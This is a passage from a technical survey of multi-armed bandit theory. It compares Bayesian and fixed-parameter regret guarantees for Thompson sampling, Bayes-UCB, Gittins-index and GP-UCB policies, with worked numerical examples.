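Now suppose the weight on G is 0.01 and G is the truth. "Always A" is the best policy under this prior, with an average regret of 1.0, so Thompson sampling averages at most 2.0. Dividing by 0.01 bounds its regret under G by 200, which is twice the largest possible regret. The truth has the same prior weight in both cases, but the mistakes lead to different actions. A learner who wrongly believes in G plays B and soon sees it lose, while one who wrongly believes in L mostly plays A, whose rewards give no information about the state, and tries B only about once in 100 rounds.

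### Two arms and two models

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how the regret of Thompson sampling depends on the prior probability p of the true parameter in the simplest nontrivial case, with two arms and two possible parameters. They proved that regret under the true parameter is at most of order √(T/p), and at most of order √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. They also found problems where Thompson sampling's regret reaches these orders, so neither bound can be improved in general.

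Liu and Li's difficult problems have the same form as the two-state example: one arm succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds with probability ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ. For the poor prior, G is true and Δ = 1/√(8pT). For the good prior, L is true and Δ = 1/√(8(1−p)T). With weight 0.01 on G and T = 1250, both formulas give the example's Δ = 0.1. The two rates are then about 354 in state G and 3.5 in state L. The bounds with constants are much wider. In G, the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 1.5, and the largest possible regret is 125. In L, the regret lies between 0.25 and 1.25.

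The poor-prior rate arises because the learner discovers its mistake slowly. It plays B in a fraction p of the rounds, and each play raises the probability of G by an expected amount proportional to pΔ². The expected rise per round is therefore proportional to p²Δ², so raising p by half takes on the order of 1/(pΔ²) rounds. With Liu and Li's choice of Δ, this is a fixed fraction of the horizon. The learner plays A for most of that time, losing Δ per round, so its total loss is of order ΔT, or √(T/p).

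With the good prior, the learner plays the worse arm B a fraction 1 − p of the time, and the gap Δ is so small that T rounds of data barely reduce this fraction. Liu and Li show that the expected weight on the wrong model stays above (1−p)/5 throughout, so regret is at least ΔT(1−p)/5.

Their upper bounds use 1/p_t, the inverse of the posterior probability of the truth θ. Under the true model this is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next reward equals its current value. Bayes' rule multiplies 1/p_t by Σ_η p_t(η)ℓ_η(x)/ℓ_θ(x), where ℓ_η(x) is the probability of reward x under model η. Averaging over x under the truth cancels the denominator and leaves Σ_η p_t(η), which is 1. With even odds in the two-state example, 1/p_t is 2. If G is true and the learner plays B, p_t rises to 0.6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 0.4 otherwise, so the average of 1/p_t is still 0.6/0.6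 + 0.4/0.4 = 2.

This limits how often the data mislead the learner. If p_t falls from p to b, then 1/p_t rises from 1/p to 1/b. The average of 1/p_t can't change, so the probability of such a fall is at most b/p. A sharper version of the argument lowers this bound to (1/p − 1)/(1/b − 1). If G is true and the odds start even, this formula gives a probability of 0.017 that losses ever exceed wins by ten, as found earlier for the stopping rule.

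To prove the √(T/p) bound, Liu and Li follow the posterior until it rises to 1.5p or falls to b = √(p/T)/Δ. Until then, the learner plays each arm with probability at least about b, so it gains evidence at a minimum rate, and its regret in this stage is at most a constant times √(T/p). The posterior falls to b first with probability at most b/p. Even if the learner then loses Δ in every round, this adds only (b/p)ΔT = √(T/p) to the expected regret. Otherwise the posterior reaches 1.5p, and the argument repeats from there with a smaller bound. The bounds form a geometric series, so their sum is of the same order as the first. A separate step handles the regret that remains once the posterior reaches 1/3.

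Dividing a Bayesian regret bound by p gives weaker rates. Bubeck and Liu's bound of 14√(KT) becomes order (√T)/p, and the entropy bound becomes order √(T log(1/p)/p). Liu and Li remove the logarithm from the second rate, and their lower bound shows that the remaining factor of 1/√p is unavoidable.

Their constants are too large for practical use. The upper bound is 1490·s·√(T/p), where s is the largest factor by which one reward's probability can differ between the models, 1.5 in the example. With p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, this is smaller than the trivial bound ΔT only after about 50 billion rounds. The entropy bound divided by p is smaller than ΔT after about 56,000 rounds, and it is the smaller of the two bounds unless p is below about e^−5,000,000.

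The lower bounds extend to two arms and any countable set of models, because a larger problem can contain a hard two-model problem. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) cites them as a warning. For any fixed p, the regret per round goes to zero, but at the rate √(T/p), it takes about 10,000/p rounds to fall to 0.01, which is 10 billion rounds when p is one in a million. Bounds for fixed priors with full support may suggest that data overcome a bad prior sooner than this.

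Liu and Li assume nothing about how models relate to each other. Suppose there are ten arms and each mean can take 100 values, all equally likely. The true model then has prior weight 10^−20, and √(T/p) is 10^10·√T. Yet Agrawal and Goyal proved good regret bounds for Thompson sampling with uniform priors over all possible means. Many models agree on which arm is best, so their combined weight matters, and trying an arm gives the learner information about all models that share its mean. Liu and Li leave the effect of such structure open.

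Liu and Li also ask whether another algorithm could do better than Thompson sampling at some values of p. EXP4, a non-Bayesian algorithm that weights expert recommendations, has the same worst-case rates up to logarithmic factors if it uses the prior as its starting weights. They conjecture that no algorithm improves on Thompson sampling's rates in the two-model problem.

### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

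Suppose the learner uses a prior Q̃, but θ actually comes from Q. If Q never gives any set of parameters more than c times the probability that Q̃ gives it, then

$$BR(T,\pi,Q)\;\le\;c\cdot BR(T,\pi,\tilde Q).$$

This holds because the average under Q equals an average under Q̃ in which each θ has weight dQ/dQ̃, the ratio of the two densities. No weight exceeds c, and regret is never negative, so the average under Q is at most c times the average under Q̃. Russo and Van Roy use this inequality to show that Bayesian regret is robust to some errors in the prior.

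In the two-state example, suppose Thompson sampling starts from even odds but the true weight on G is 0.99. The largest ratio is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the bound of 6.6 on its average regret becomes about 13. If the learner instead assumes 0.99 and the true odds are even, the largest ratio is 0.5/0.01 = 50. The bound is then 50 × 0.24 = 12, about the same, because low average regret under the confident prior offsets the large ratio. Dividing by the prior probability is the special case where Q puts all its mass on θ₀.

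The largest ratio can be infinite even when the two priors look alike. With normal priors centred at 0, if the learner's prior has twice the true standard deviation, the largest ratio is 2 for one unknown mean and 2^10 = 1024 for ten independent ones. If the learner's prior is even slightly too narrow, the ratio has no upper limit, because the true prior gives far more weight to extreme values. The ratio is also unbounded if the priors have the same width but different centres. Bounds based on total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that two priors give to any event, remain finite in these cases, but their penalty grows with the horizon.

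### Symmetric problems

Average and maximum regret over θ differ only if regret varies with θ. Russo and Van Roy give an example where it doesn't. The actions fill the unit ball in d dimensions, action a has mean reward θ·a, and θ lies on a sphere of known radius. The learner runs Thompson sampling with a uniform prior on the sphere.

Applying the same rotation to θ and to every action the learner plays leaves θ·a unchanged, so the rewards have the same distribution as before. The prior doesn't change either, so the posterior rotates with the data, and so does the learner's next draw. The rotated game is therefore as likely as the original and has the same regret. Any point on the sphere can be rotated to any other, so the regret is the same at every θ, and the Bayesian regret equals the worst-case regret over the sphere. For θ of length 1, rewards in [−1, 1], d = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound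 of Gouverneur and colleagues limits the average regret to about 3,200, and by symmetry the same limit holds at every θ.

The actions, the prior and the policy must all be symmetric. If some actions are missing from the ball, or if the prior favours one side of the sphere, regret can differ between parameters. If θ may lie anywhere inside the ball, symmetry makes regret equal only among parameters of the same length, because a rotation doesn't change a parameter's length.

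In most problems regret varies with the parameter, and a uniform prior can make the average look much better than the worst case. For two arms with a uniform density for the gap and T = 10,000, the rough formula above gave an average of about 37 and a worst case of about 300. Russo and Van Roy conclude that a designer who wants a strong minimax bound should avoid a uniform prior and put more weight on the hardest parameters, as the least favourable prior does.

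### When every parameter has probability zero

With a continuous prior, Q(θ₀) is zero and division fails. The natural repair is to divide by the probability of a small neighbourhood of θ₀, whose members should have similar regret. If regret at θ₀ exceeds regret at any parameter within distance r by at most D_r, then

$$R(T,\pi,\theta_0)\;\le\;\frac{BR(T,\pi,Q)}{Q(\text{within } r \text{ of } \theta_0)}+D_r .$$

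Take two arms whose rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, and whose means are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Consider parameters whose two means are both within r of those at θ₀. Moving between them changes regret in two ways. The gap between the arms changes by at most 2r, which adds up to at most 2rT over the game. The reward distributions also change, so the learner may act differently. Each reward contributes a divergence of at most r²/2, so T rewards contribute at most Tr²/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event then changes by at most r√T/2. Since regret lies between 0 and T, its expectation changes by at most rT^{3/2}/2, and

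$$D_r\;\le\;2rT+\tfrac12\,r\,T^{3/2}.$$

To keep D_r to order √T, the radius must be of order 1/T. With T = 10,000 and r = 1/T, D_r is at most 52. But the neighbourhood is then a square with sides of 2/T and prior probability 4 × 10^−8. Dividing an average regret of 37 by this probability gives a bound of about 925 million, far above the trivial bound of 10,000.

A wider neighbourhood has more probability but a larger D_r. The best radius in this example is about 0.033, and the bound is still about 25,700. Each additional unknown mean makes the neighbourhood less probable. With only one unknown mean, the best radius gives a bound below T for large enough T, but that bound is of order T^{3/4} log T, much weaker than the √T from a direct worst-case analysis.

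The argument also depends on regret changing gradually with θ. Liu and Li note that if there are uncountably many unrelated models, Thompson sampling can have regret proportional to T under most of them.

A direct analysis at fixed θ can avoid the division. Feel-Good Thompson Sampling gives extra posterior weight to models that predict high rewards. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) proves a bound for it that also depends on the prior probability of a 1/T neighbourhood of the truth, but only through its logarithm. For linear rewards with a uniform prior, the inverse of this probability is at most (2T)^d. With d = 2 and T = 10,000, this limit is 4 × 10^8, but its logarithm is only about 20, and the leading term of the regret bound is about 2,800. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so overcoming a small prior probability p takes about log(1/p) units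 of evidence. The extra weight makes the learner collect that evidence, which ordinary Thompson sampling doesn't do in Liu and Li's poor-prior problem.

### Functions that the prior never produces

The gap between the two kinds of guarantee is widest when the unknown is a function, such as the effect of every dose. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, and so determines how smooth the functions are. Two standard choices are the squared exponential kernel, whose functions are very smooth, and the Matérn family, whose parameter ν sets the smoothness.

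Fixed-function analyses use the same kernel to define a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a set of functions with a norm that measures how rough each function is relative to the kernel. The analyst assumes that the unknown function has a norm of at most some B and proves a bound for all such functions. The prior gives the set of these functions probability zero.

To see why, write a draw from the process as a sum over basis functions e₁, e₂, … that the kernel determines,

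$$f(x)=\sum_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,z_i\,e_i(x),$$

where the λ_i are positive numbers that shrink towards zero and the z_i are independent standard normal variables. The squared RKHS norm of a function Σ a_i e_i is Σ a_i²/λ_i, so for a draw from the process it is Σ z_i². Each term averages 1. With ten terms, as in a ten-dimensional linear problem, the sum is around 10 and the draw lies in the space. With infinitely many terms, the sum is infinite with probability one. *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel* (2024) concludes that in essentially no case of interest does a process's own RKHS contain its draws.

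None of the conversions works here, because the functions of finite RKHS norm together have probability zero under the prior. A Bayesian guarantee could therefore fail at every one of them, and a bound that holds for all of them doesn't cover a typical draw from the prior. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes a partial workaround. By a theorem of Driscoll, draws lie in the RKHS of another kernel if that space is sufficiently larger. An analyst can therefore apply a fixed-function theorem with a rougher kernel, but the regret bound is then higher. In one dimension, draws from a Matérn process with ν = 2.5 lie in the spaces with ν below 2, where the fixed-function rate is about T^0.6 instead of √T.

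In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) proved both a Bayesian and a frequentist guarantee for GP-UCB, which plays the point where the posterior mean plus √β posterior standard deviations is highest. Both guarantees bound regret by a multiple of √(Tβγ), where γ is the maximum information gain, the most that T observations can reveal about the function. Srinivas and colleagues comment that neither theorem "encompasses the other".

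The two theorems require very different values of β. With 1,000 possible points, T = 1000 and a failure probability of 0.1, β is about 47 under the theorem for draws from the process, so the policy adds 6.9 standard deviations. The theorem for fixed functions requires β to be at least 300γ log³(T/δ). Even if γ were 1, this would be about 234,000, or 484 standard deviations. In simulations with functions drawn from the process, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing the smaller β by five, which leaves about 3 standard deviations.

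Later work has improved both kinds of bound, but their rates still differ. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) shows that GP-UCB has regret of about √T with high probability on functions drawn from the process, and Takeno and Iwazaki prove the same for Thompson sampling. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (Iwazaki, 2026) collects the current rates for fixed functions. The table gives both kinds of rate for d = 5 and T = 1,000,000, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors.

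| Kernel | Draw from the process | Worst function with bounded norm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | √T log T ≈ 13,800 | √(T (log T)^d) ≈ 709,000 |
| Matérn, ν = 2.5 | √T = 1,000 | T^0.75 ≈ 31,600 |

The fixed-function rates are close to the best possible. For the Matérn kernel, they match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For the squared exponential kernel, Iwazaki raised the lower bound from √(T (log T)^{d/2}) to √(T (log T)^d/(log log T)^d) when the points lie on a sphere. In the table's setting, the bound rises from about 26,600 to about 63,500.

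The functions in the last column are smoother than draws from the process, yet the regret is higher. In the lower-bound proofs Iwazaki describes, the difficult functions are nearly flat except for one low bump that could be in many places. The height of the bump depends on T, so that the learner only just fails to find it. With probability close to one, a draw from the process has a single highest peak, with a curved top, clearly above every other local peak. None of this changes as T grows, so the learner can soon concentrate on a small region. The worst gap and the average over gaps differed in the same way in the two-armed problem. The constants in the bounds for draws depend on how clear the peak is, and Takeno and Iwazaki point out that no one has worked out how these constants behave for the rarer, more difficult draws.

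A Gaussian process prior can still be useful for a fixed function in the RKHS, because it gives positive probability to functions that are hard to tell apart from that function. Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*. They require the prior to give probability at least exp(−Ctε_t²), for a constant C, to functions within about ε_t of the truth, with distance measured at the points played so far. The prior probability therefore enters through its logarithm again.

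Roy and colleagues then bound the fixed-function regret of Thompson sampling with a posterior that they make wider than Bayes' rule gives. For the squared exponential kernel, the bound grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel, it grows as T to the power (2ν + 3d)/(4ν + 2d), and this exponent is below 1 only if d is less than 2ν. The table uses ν = 2.5 and d = 5, which make the exponent 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound there. In the same setting, Thompson sampling has regret of about √T on functions drawn from its prior.

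## Bayesian policies scored at a fixed parameter

Converting an average into a bound at one θ gave weak results in most of the cases above. Analyzing the policy directly at that θ often gives a much better bound, at least when a reward from one arm gives no information about the others. In that setting, several Bayesian policies come within a constant factor of the best possible regret at every fixed θ, for a wide range of priors. Most exceptions occur because the best arm gives low rewards the first few times and the policy takes too long to try it again.

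### Why data usually wash out the prior

Suppose an arm's rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, and the learner has a normal prior on its mean, centred at ν with variance σ₀². After n rewards with average x̄, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\nu/\sigma_0^2+n\bar x}{1/\sigma_0^2+n}.$$

The prior counts as much as 1/σ₀² extra rewards that all equal ν. A prior standard deviation of 0.1 counts as 100 rewards, so the prior has half the weight after 100 plays and 1% after 10,000. More generally, when the data don't depend on the learner's choices, Bayesian and frequentist inference agree in large samples, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

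In a bandit, n is the number of times the arm is played, which depends on the policy. Suppose the prior above is centred at 0, the arm's true mean is 1, and another arm is known to pay 0.5. A learner who always plays the arm with the higher posterior mean never tries the first arm, so the prior keeps its full weight even after a million rounds. Komiyama (2022), in *Bayes Optimal Algorithm is Suboptimal in Frequentist Best Arm Identification*, points out that the Bernstein–von Mises equivalence does not carry over to adaptive sampling, because the number of plays depends on earlier rewards and on the algorithm. Even an asymptotic result in T therefore needs a proof that the policy plays the best arm often enough early on, as Lattimore notes.

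### Thompson sampling with Beta priors

For success-or-failure rewards, the usual prior is an independent uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), on each arm's success rate. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). Agrawal and Goyal proved in later work that Thompson sampling with Beta priors has regret at most of order √(KT log T), whatever the true success rates. Bubeck and Liu proved a rate of √(KT) for regret averaged over the prior, for any prior. Ignoring constants, these rates are about 960 and 316 for K = 10 and T = 10,000.

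Thompson sampling with a uniform prior is also asymptotically optimal at each fixed set of success rates. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, credit this result to Kaufmann, Korda and Munos. Korda and colleagues then extended it to other one-parameter reward families using the Jeffreys prior, a standard "uninformative" prior derived from the reward model.

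A small calculation shows why bad luck does little harm here. Let arm B succeed with probability 0.6, let A be known to succeed half the time, and start B with a uniform prior. If B fails n times in a row at the start, its posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5^(n+1). The learner then needs 2^(n+1) rounds on average to play B again. After ten failures that is about 2,000 rounds, but ten failures have a probability of only 0.0001. In general, the probability of the streak times the length of the wait is

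$$0.4^n\times 2^{n+1}=2\times 0.8^n,$$

which adds up to 10 rounds over all n. At a loss of 0.1 per round, opening streaks of failures add at most 1 to the expected regret, for any horizon. The policy works because long waits are rare enough to make up for their length.

### Posterior quantiles under many priors

Results for Thompson sampling cover specific priors. Kaufmann's theorem for Bayes-UCB, which ranks arms by a high quantile of the posterior, covers a much wider class. It applies to one-parameter exponential families, which include success-or-failure rewards, Poisson rewards and normal rewards with known variance. The priors must be independent and have a positive density at every possible mean, the true means must lie in a known interval strictly inside the possible range, and the constant c in the quantile level must be at least 7. Under these conditions, Bayes-UCB reaches the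 Lai–Robbins bound at every fixed θ.

The prior drops out because the policy works on a logarithmic scale. After n plays with average x, Kaufmann shows that the posterior probability of a mean above v, for v > x, lies between

$$\frac{A}{n}\,e^{-n\,d(x,v)}\quad\text{and}\quad B\sqrt n\,e^{-n\,d(x,v)},$$

where d(x, v) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions with means x and v. The prior affects only the constants A and B. Bayes-UCB compares this probability with roughly 1/t, so in logarithms the prior shifts the comparison by a fixed amount while log t keeps growing.

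That shift can be large at realistic horizons. If the prior density is 1,000 times lower near the best arm's true mean than elsewhere, the learner explores that arm roughly as if log t were 6.9 smaller. This cancels log t at t = 1000, and the shift doesn't fall to a tenth of log t until about t = 10^30. Kaufmann leaves open how the prior affects the lower-order terms of the regret.

She also compared the policies in the simulations summarised below. The benchmark is the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound in the first three rows, and of the log² T lower bound on Bayesian regret in the last row. The UCB policy kl-UCB uses the divergence d in its confidence intervals. Its variants, kl-UCB⁺ and kl-UCB-H⁺, explore an arm less the more often they have played it.

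| Problem | Horizon, runs | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, success rates 0.05 and 0.15 | 1,000; 10,000 runs | 14 | Finite-horizon Gittins policy clearly lowest |
| Two arms, success rates 0.75 and 0.8 | 1,000; 10,000 runs | 47 | Bayesian index policies comparable to or better than kl-UCB and Thompson sampling |
| Five arms, exponential rewards, means 1 to 3 | 20,000; 50,000 runs | 576 | Bayes-UCB and the kl-UCB variants beat kl-UCB and compete with Thompson sampling |
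| 5 to 20 arms, success rates drawn from a uniform prior | 20,000; 50,000 runs | 65 to 89 | Thompson sampling and the kl-UCB variants match the benchmark's growth rate; Bayes-UCB and kl-UCB grow faster |

Kaufmann warns that the Lai–Robbins term is too pessimistic at such horizons. In the second row the term is 47, although playing the worse arm in every round would lose only 50.

The last row shows that Bayes-UCB, a Bayesian policy, has the optimal leading term at every fixed θ but apparently not for the average. Kaufmann conjectures the result for the average from simulations but does not prove it. Both results can hold because near-ties dominate the average, and at a near-tie the fixed-θ formula holds only at horizons far beyond T.

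### The Gittins strategy and the Bayes-optimal policy

The finite-horizon Gittins strategy plays the arm with the highest Gittins index. For normal rewards with standard deviation 1 and a flat prior, after one play of each arm, Lattimore proves that its regret at every θ satisfies

$$R\;\le\;c\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\Big(\frac{\log T}{\Delta_a}+\Delta_a\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad R\;\le\;c'\Big(\sqrt{KT\log T}+\sum_a\Delta_a\Big),$$

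for constants c and c′ that he does not compute. For any other independent normal priors with positive variance, the first bound still holds in the limit, with a constant that does not depend on the prior.

The proof must account for the policy becoming less optimistic as the end approaches. In the last rounds an arm's index is close to its posterior mean, so an arm that looks bad by mistake may never be played again. Lattimore shows that the policy plays good arms often enough in the first half of the game that their averages are reliable in the second.

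The guarantee has the right order, but its constant is larger than the Lai–Robbins one. Lattimore attributes this to the strategy wrongly abandoning the best arm with probability of order (log T)/T. Each such mistake can add regret proportional to T, so these mistakes contribute a term of order log T. A standard UCB policy makes the mistake with probability of order 1/T, so its mistakes contribute only a constant.

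With two arms, both guarantees extend to the Bayes-optimal policy. Lattimore shows that this policy never plays an arm whose posterior mean plus a UCB-style bonus is below the other arm's Gittins index. If it did, the learner could do better by first playing the other arm for as long as that arm's index justified it, then returning to the original plan.

The Gittins strategy and the Bayes-optimal policy can choose different arms. Suppose two rounds remain, arm 1 has posterior mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has posterior variance 1/2. The Gittins strategy plays arm 2 if that arm's posterior mean is above 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal policy plays it only if the mean is above 0.116. In Lattimore's simulation with two arms and T = 2000, the two policies had almost indistinguishable regret.

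He also compared the Gittins strategy under a flat prior with UCB, Thompson sampling and OCUCB, a UCB policy that uses knowledge of the horizon. The experiments used 2, 5 or 10 arms and horizons of 1,000 and 10,000. The best arm had mean 0 and the others had mean −Δ, for a range of values of Δ. The Gittins strategy had much lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, and slightly lower regret than OCUCB in most cases. The drawback is that building the table of indices took about 17 hours on eight processor cores.

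### Uninformative priors that fail

The results so far assume that each arm has one unknown parameter. Honda and Takemura study normal rewards whose mean and variance are both unknown. They run Thompson sampling with priors whose density is proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α), where σ² is an arm's reward variance and the designer chooses α. A lower α gives more weight to large variances. These priors are improper, so we can compare them only by fixed-parameter regret.

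| α | Prior | Regret of Thompson sampling at fixed θ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Uniform in the variance | Asymptotically optimal |
| −1/2 | Uniform in the standard deviation | Asymptotically optimal |
| 0 | Reference prior | Misses the optimal constant, at least in some problems |
| 1/2 | Jeffreys prior | Grows as a power of T |

The Jeffreys and reference priors are the standard uninformative choices. Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior is optimal in one-parameter families, but it can fail badly with two unknown parameters, because a few low rewards that happen to be close together make the posterior far too narrow.

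Suppose the best arm has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other arm is known to give a reward of 0. If the best arm's first two rewards are −0.50 and −0.51, the learner infers a tiny variance. Under the Jeffreys prior, its draws of the best arm's mean exceed 0 only about once in 41,000 rounds.

As with the streaks of failures, the question is whether such waits are rare enough. Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the best arm's first n rewards from their average, and suppose that the average is below the other arm's mean. When S is small, the probability of a draw above the other arm's mean is proportional to S^((n−1)/2+α). The density of S near zero is proportional to S^((n−3)/2). The expected wait is therefore proportional to

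$$\int_0 S^{(n-3)/2}\,S^{-(n-1)/2-\alpha}\,dS=\int_0 S^{-1-\alpha}\,dS ,$$

which is finite near zero only if α is negative. The learner cannot wait longer than the horizon, so an infinite integral turns into regret that grows with T. For the Jeffreys prior with two initial plays, Honda and Takemura's calculation gives a regret of order √T at least, at a fixed gap where log T is possible.

They describe these priors as risky in expectation but not necessarily bad, because the large average regret comes from a small probability of enormous regret. They expect the priors to do well under a criterion that tolerates a small chance of failure.

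### When only the final recommendation counts

In some trials, the final choice matters much more than the rewards along the way. For example, a company may test three designs on a few thousand customers and then sell one to millions. The usual score for such trials is simple regret, the difference between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm the learner recommends after T rounds.

At any fixed θ, some policies make simple regret shrink exponentially in T. One is successive rejects, which drops the worst-looking arm at the end of each stage. When simple regret is averaged over a smooth prior, the best possible rate is only 1/T, because of near-ties. A gap of about 1/√T has a prior probability of order 1/√T, and choosing the wrong arm then gives simple regret of about 1/√T.

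Komiyama shows that the policy with the lowest average simple regret may not have exponentially decreasing simple regret at a fixed parameter. With normal rewards of standard deviation 1, a flat prior and three arms with means 0, 0 and Δ, the simple regret of the Bayes-optimal policy is at least of order T^−C for some constant C.

The failure starts when arm 3, the best arm, gives a very low first reward while arms 1 and 2 keep nearly equal averages. The Bayes-optimal policy plays the arm whose next reward is expected to improve the final recommendation most. Suppose one round is left, arms 1 and 2 have equal averages after 500 plays each, and arm 3's only reward was 4 below those averages. Another play of arm 1 raises the expected mean of the recommended arm by about 0.0008. A play of arm 3 can raise it by at most 0.000007, because under the posterior arm 3 is almost certainly worse than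 the other two. The policy therefore keeps playing arms 1 and 2 to find out which is better, although they are equal, and never returns to arm 3.

This happens because the Bayes-optimal policy minimises an average of order 1/T, and making failure rarer at a wide gap hardly changes that average. Komiyama notes that a similar result holds even if the prior for each arm is a normal distribution centred on its true mean, so a misleading prior isn't the cause.

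The theorem concerns rates, and with its constants the failure is far too small for a user to see. The lower bound in the proof is below T^−380, or 10^−1140 at T = 1000. The exponential guarantee falls below this bound only at large horizons, where both are negligible.

### The price of a favourite

A prior can also favour one arm on purpose. A company might want very low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. Lattimore, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, works out what this costs for any policy, Bayesian or not. Let B_a be the policy's worst-case regret measured against arm a, which equals its ordinary regret when a is the best arm. For gaps of at most 1, and up to constant factors, the achievable combinations are those that satisfy

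$$B_a\;\ge\;\min\Big\{T,\ \sum_{j\ne a}\frac{T}{B_j}\Big\}\quad\text{for every arm } a.$$

With two arms, B₁ times B₂ must therefore be at least T. For T = 10,000, a policy can have a worst-case regret of about 100 for each arm, or 10 for arm 1 and 1,000 for arm 2. If the worst-case regret for arm 1 stays constant as T grows, the worst-case regret for arm 2 is proportional to T. With K arms, some arm must have a worst-case regret of at least (K − 1)T/B₁.

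The two-arm trade-off arises because the learner must play arm 2 about 1/ε² times to notice that it is better by ε. If arm 1 is better by ε instead, those plays lose about 1/ε in total. If that loss can be at most B₁, the learner cannot reliably notice an advantage of arm 2 smaller than about 1/B₁. When arm 2 is better by about 1/B₁, the learner therefore loses about T/B₁ over the game.

Liu and Li's rates for Thompson sampling fit this trade-off. They are √(T/w) when a model with prior weight w is true and √(wT) when its rival is true, and their product is T. Bandit feedback causes the high regret when w is small. If the learner saw every arm's reward in each round, its regret against an arm with prior weight 0.0001 would be only about 300 over 10,000 rounds.

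The frontier limits how much a good prior can help at one θ without hurting performance at another. Under the Gittins strategy, data eventually outweigh a bad prior, but at a finite horizon a policy that does unusually well for one arm must do worse for others. Lattimore writes of this tradeoff that "the Bayesian algorithm cannot save you".

### Rare runs with very high regret

Fixed-parameter regret is still an average over the noise in the rewards. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied how much regret varies between runs of policies that reach the Lai–Robbins bound, including Thompson sampling and kl-UCB. For two arms with normal rewards of standard deviation 1, a gap of 0.5 and T = 10,000, limit theorems from their 2022 paper imply that a typical run has a regret of about 37, give or take 17. But for normal rewards, the probability of a regret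 above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. The probability of losing a constant fraction of the maximum regret, which is 5,000 in this example, is therefore of order 1/T, up to factors that change more slowly than any power of T.

Unlucky early rewards from the best arm are again the cause. Write d(z, μ) for the divergence between rewards with mean z and rewards with mean μ, and let the true means be μ₁ for the best arm and μ₂ for the other. If the best arm's rewards look as if their mean were some low value z, an optimal policy plays that arm only about log T/d(z, μ₂) times. The probability that this many rewards look so bad is about

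$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\log T}{d(z,\mu_2)}\,d(z,\mu_1)\Big)=T^{-d(z,\mu_1)/d(z,\mu_2)} .$$

For normal rewards, d(z, μ) is proportional to (z − μ)², so the ratio in the exponent approaches 1 as z falls. Overestimating the worse arm could also cause high regret, but the learner would keep playing that arm, and sustaining the overestimate would take a number of lucky rewards proportional to T. The probability of that shrinks exponentially in T.

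Success-or-failure rewards have lighter tails because z cannot go below 0. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the exponent is log 0.4/log 0.5, or about 1.32. The Thompson sampling example above has the same exponent because a wait of x rounds needs about log₂ x failures in a row, which have probability x^−1.32. As the two rates get closer, the exponent approaches 1.

The heavy tail greatly increases the averages of higher powers of regret. Fan and Glynn show that for normal rewards the average of R^p grows at least about as fast as T^(p−1) for p > 1. The root-mean-square regret therefore grows at least about as fast as √T, while the average regret grows as log T. Someone who cares about the worst runs could reject a policy that is optimal in expectation at every θ.

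More exploration makes high regret rarer. Fan and Glynn show that if a UCB policy explores 1 + b times as much, the probability that its regret exceeds x falls at least about as fast as x^−(1+b). Doubling the exploration changes this bound from 1/x to 1/x² and roughly doubles the expected regret at large T.

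## Linear rewards, where the average guarantee does not carry over

Thompson sampling does well at a fixed parameter when the learner has to investigate each arm separately. In many problems, though, a reward from one action also gives information about others. Its Bayesian regret is then close to the best possible, but its regret at a fixed parameter can be far higher. Even a wrong assumption about the noise can make its regret grow in proportion to T for a very long time. The linear bandit is the simplest problem where this happens.

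### Actions that share their unknowns

In a linear bandit, an action is a vector a of d known numbers, and its mean reward is θ·a for an unknown vector θ. A shop might describe each of its adverts by 50 features, with θ giving the effect of each feature on sales. One customer's response to one advert then gives some information about every advert that shares its features, and the shop has only 50 unknowns to learn even if it has millions of adverts. The set of available actions can change from round to round. The ordinary K-armed bandit is the special case where the actions are the unit vectors e₁, …, e_K, which have a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere.

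Linear Thompson sampling usually assumes that each coordinate of θ has a standard normal prior and that the noise has standard deviation 1. The posterior is then normal, with a mean θ̂ and a precision matrix

$$V_t = I+\sum_{s<t}a_s a_s^{\top}.$$

In each round the learner draws θ̃ from the posterior and plays the action with the highest θ̃·a. Each play adds posterior precision in the direction of the chosen action. The posterior standard deviation of an action's mean reward is s(a) = √(aᵀV⁻¹a), where V is the posterior precision matrix.

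A UCB policy adds a multiple of s(a) to θ̂·a and picks the action with the highest total. Russo and Van Roy point out that this can be much harder to compute than Thompson sampling's choice. If the actions fill a polytope, Thompson sampling finds the best action for a single draw by solving a linear program, which computers do quickly, but maximising the upper confidence bound is NP-hard. A strong guarantee for Thompson sampling would therefore be useful in practice.

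Proofs for both policies rely on a limit to how long the learner can stay uncertain about the actions it plays. If actions have length at most 1, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t(a_t)^2\;\le\;2d\log\Big(1+\frac Td\Big),$$

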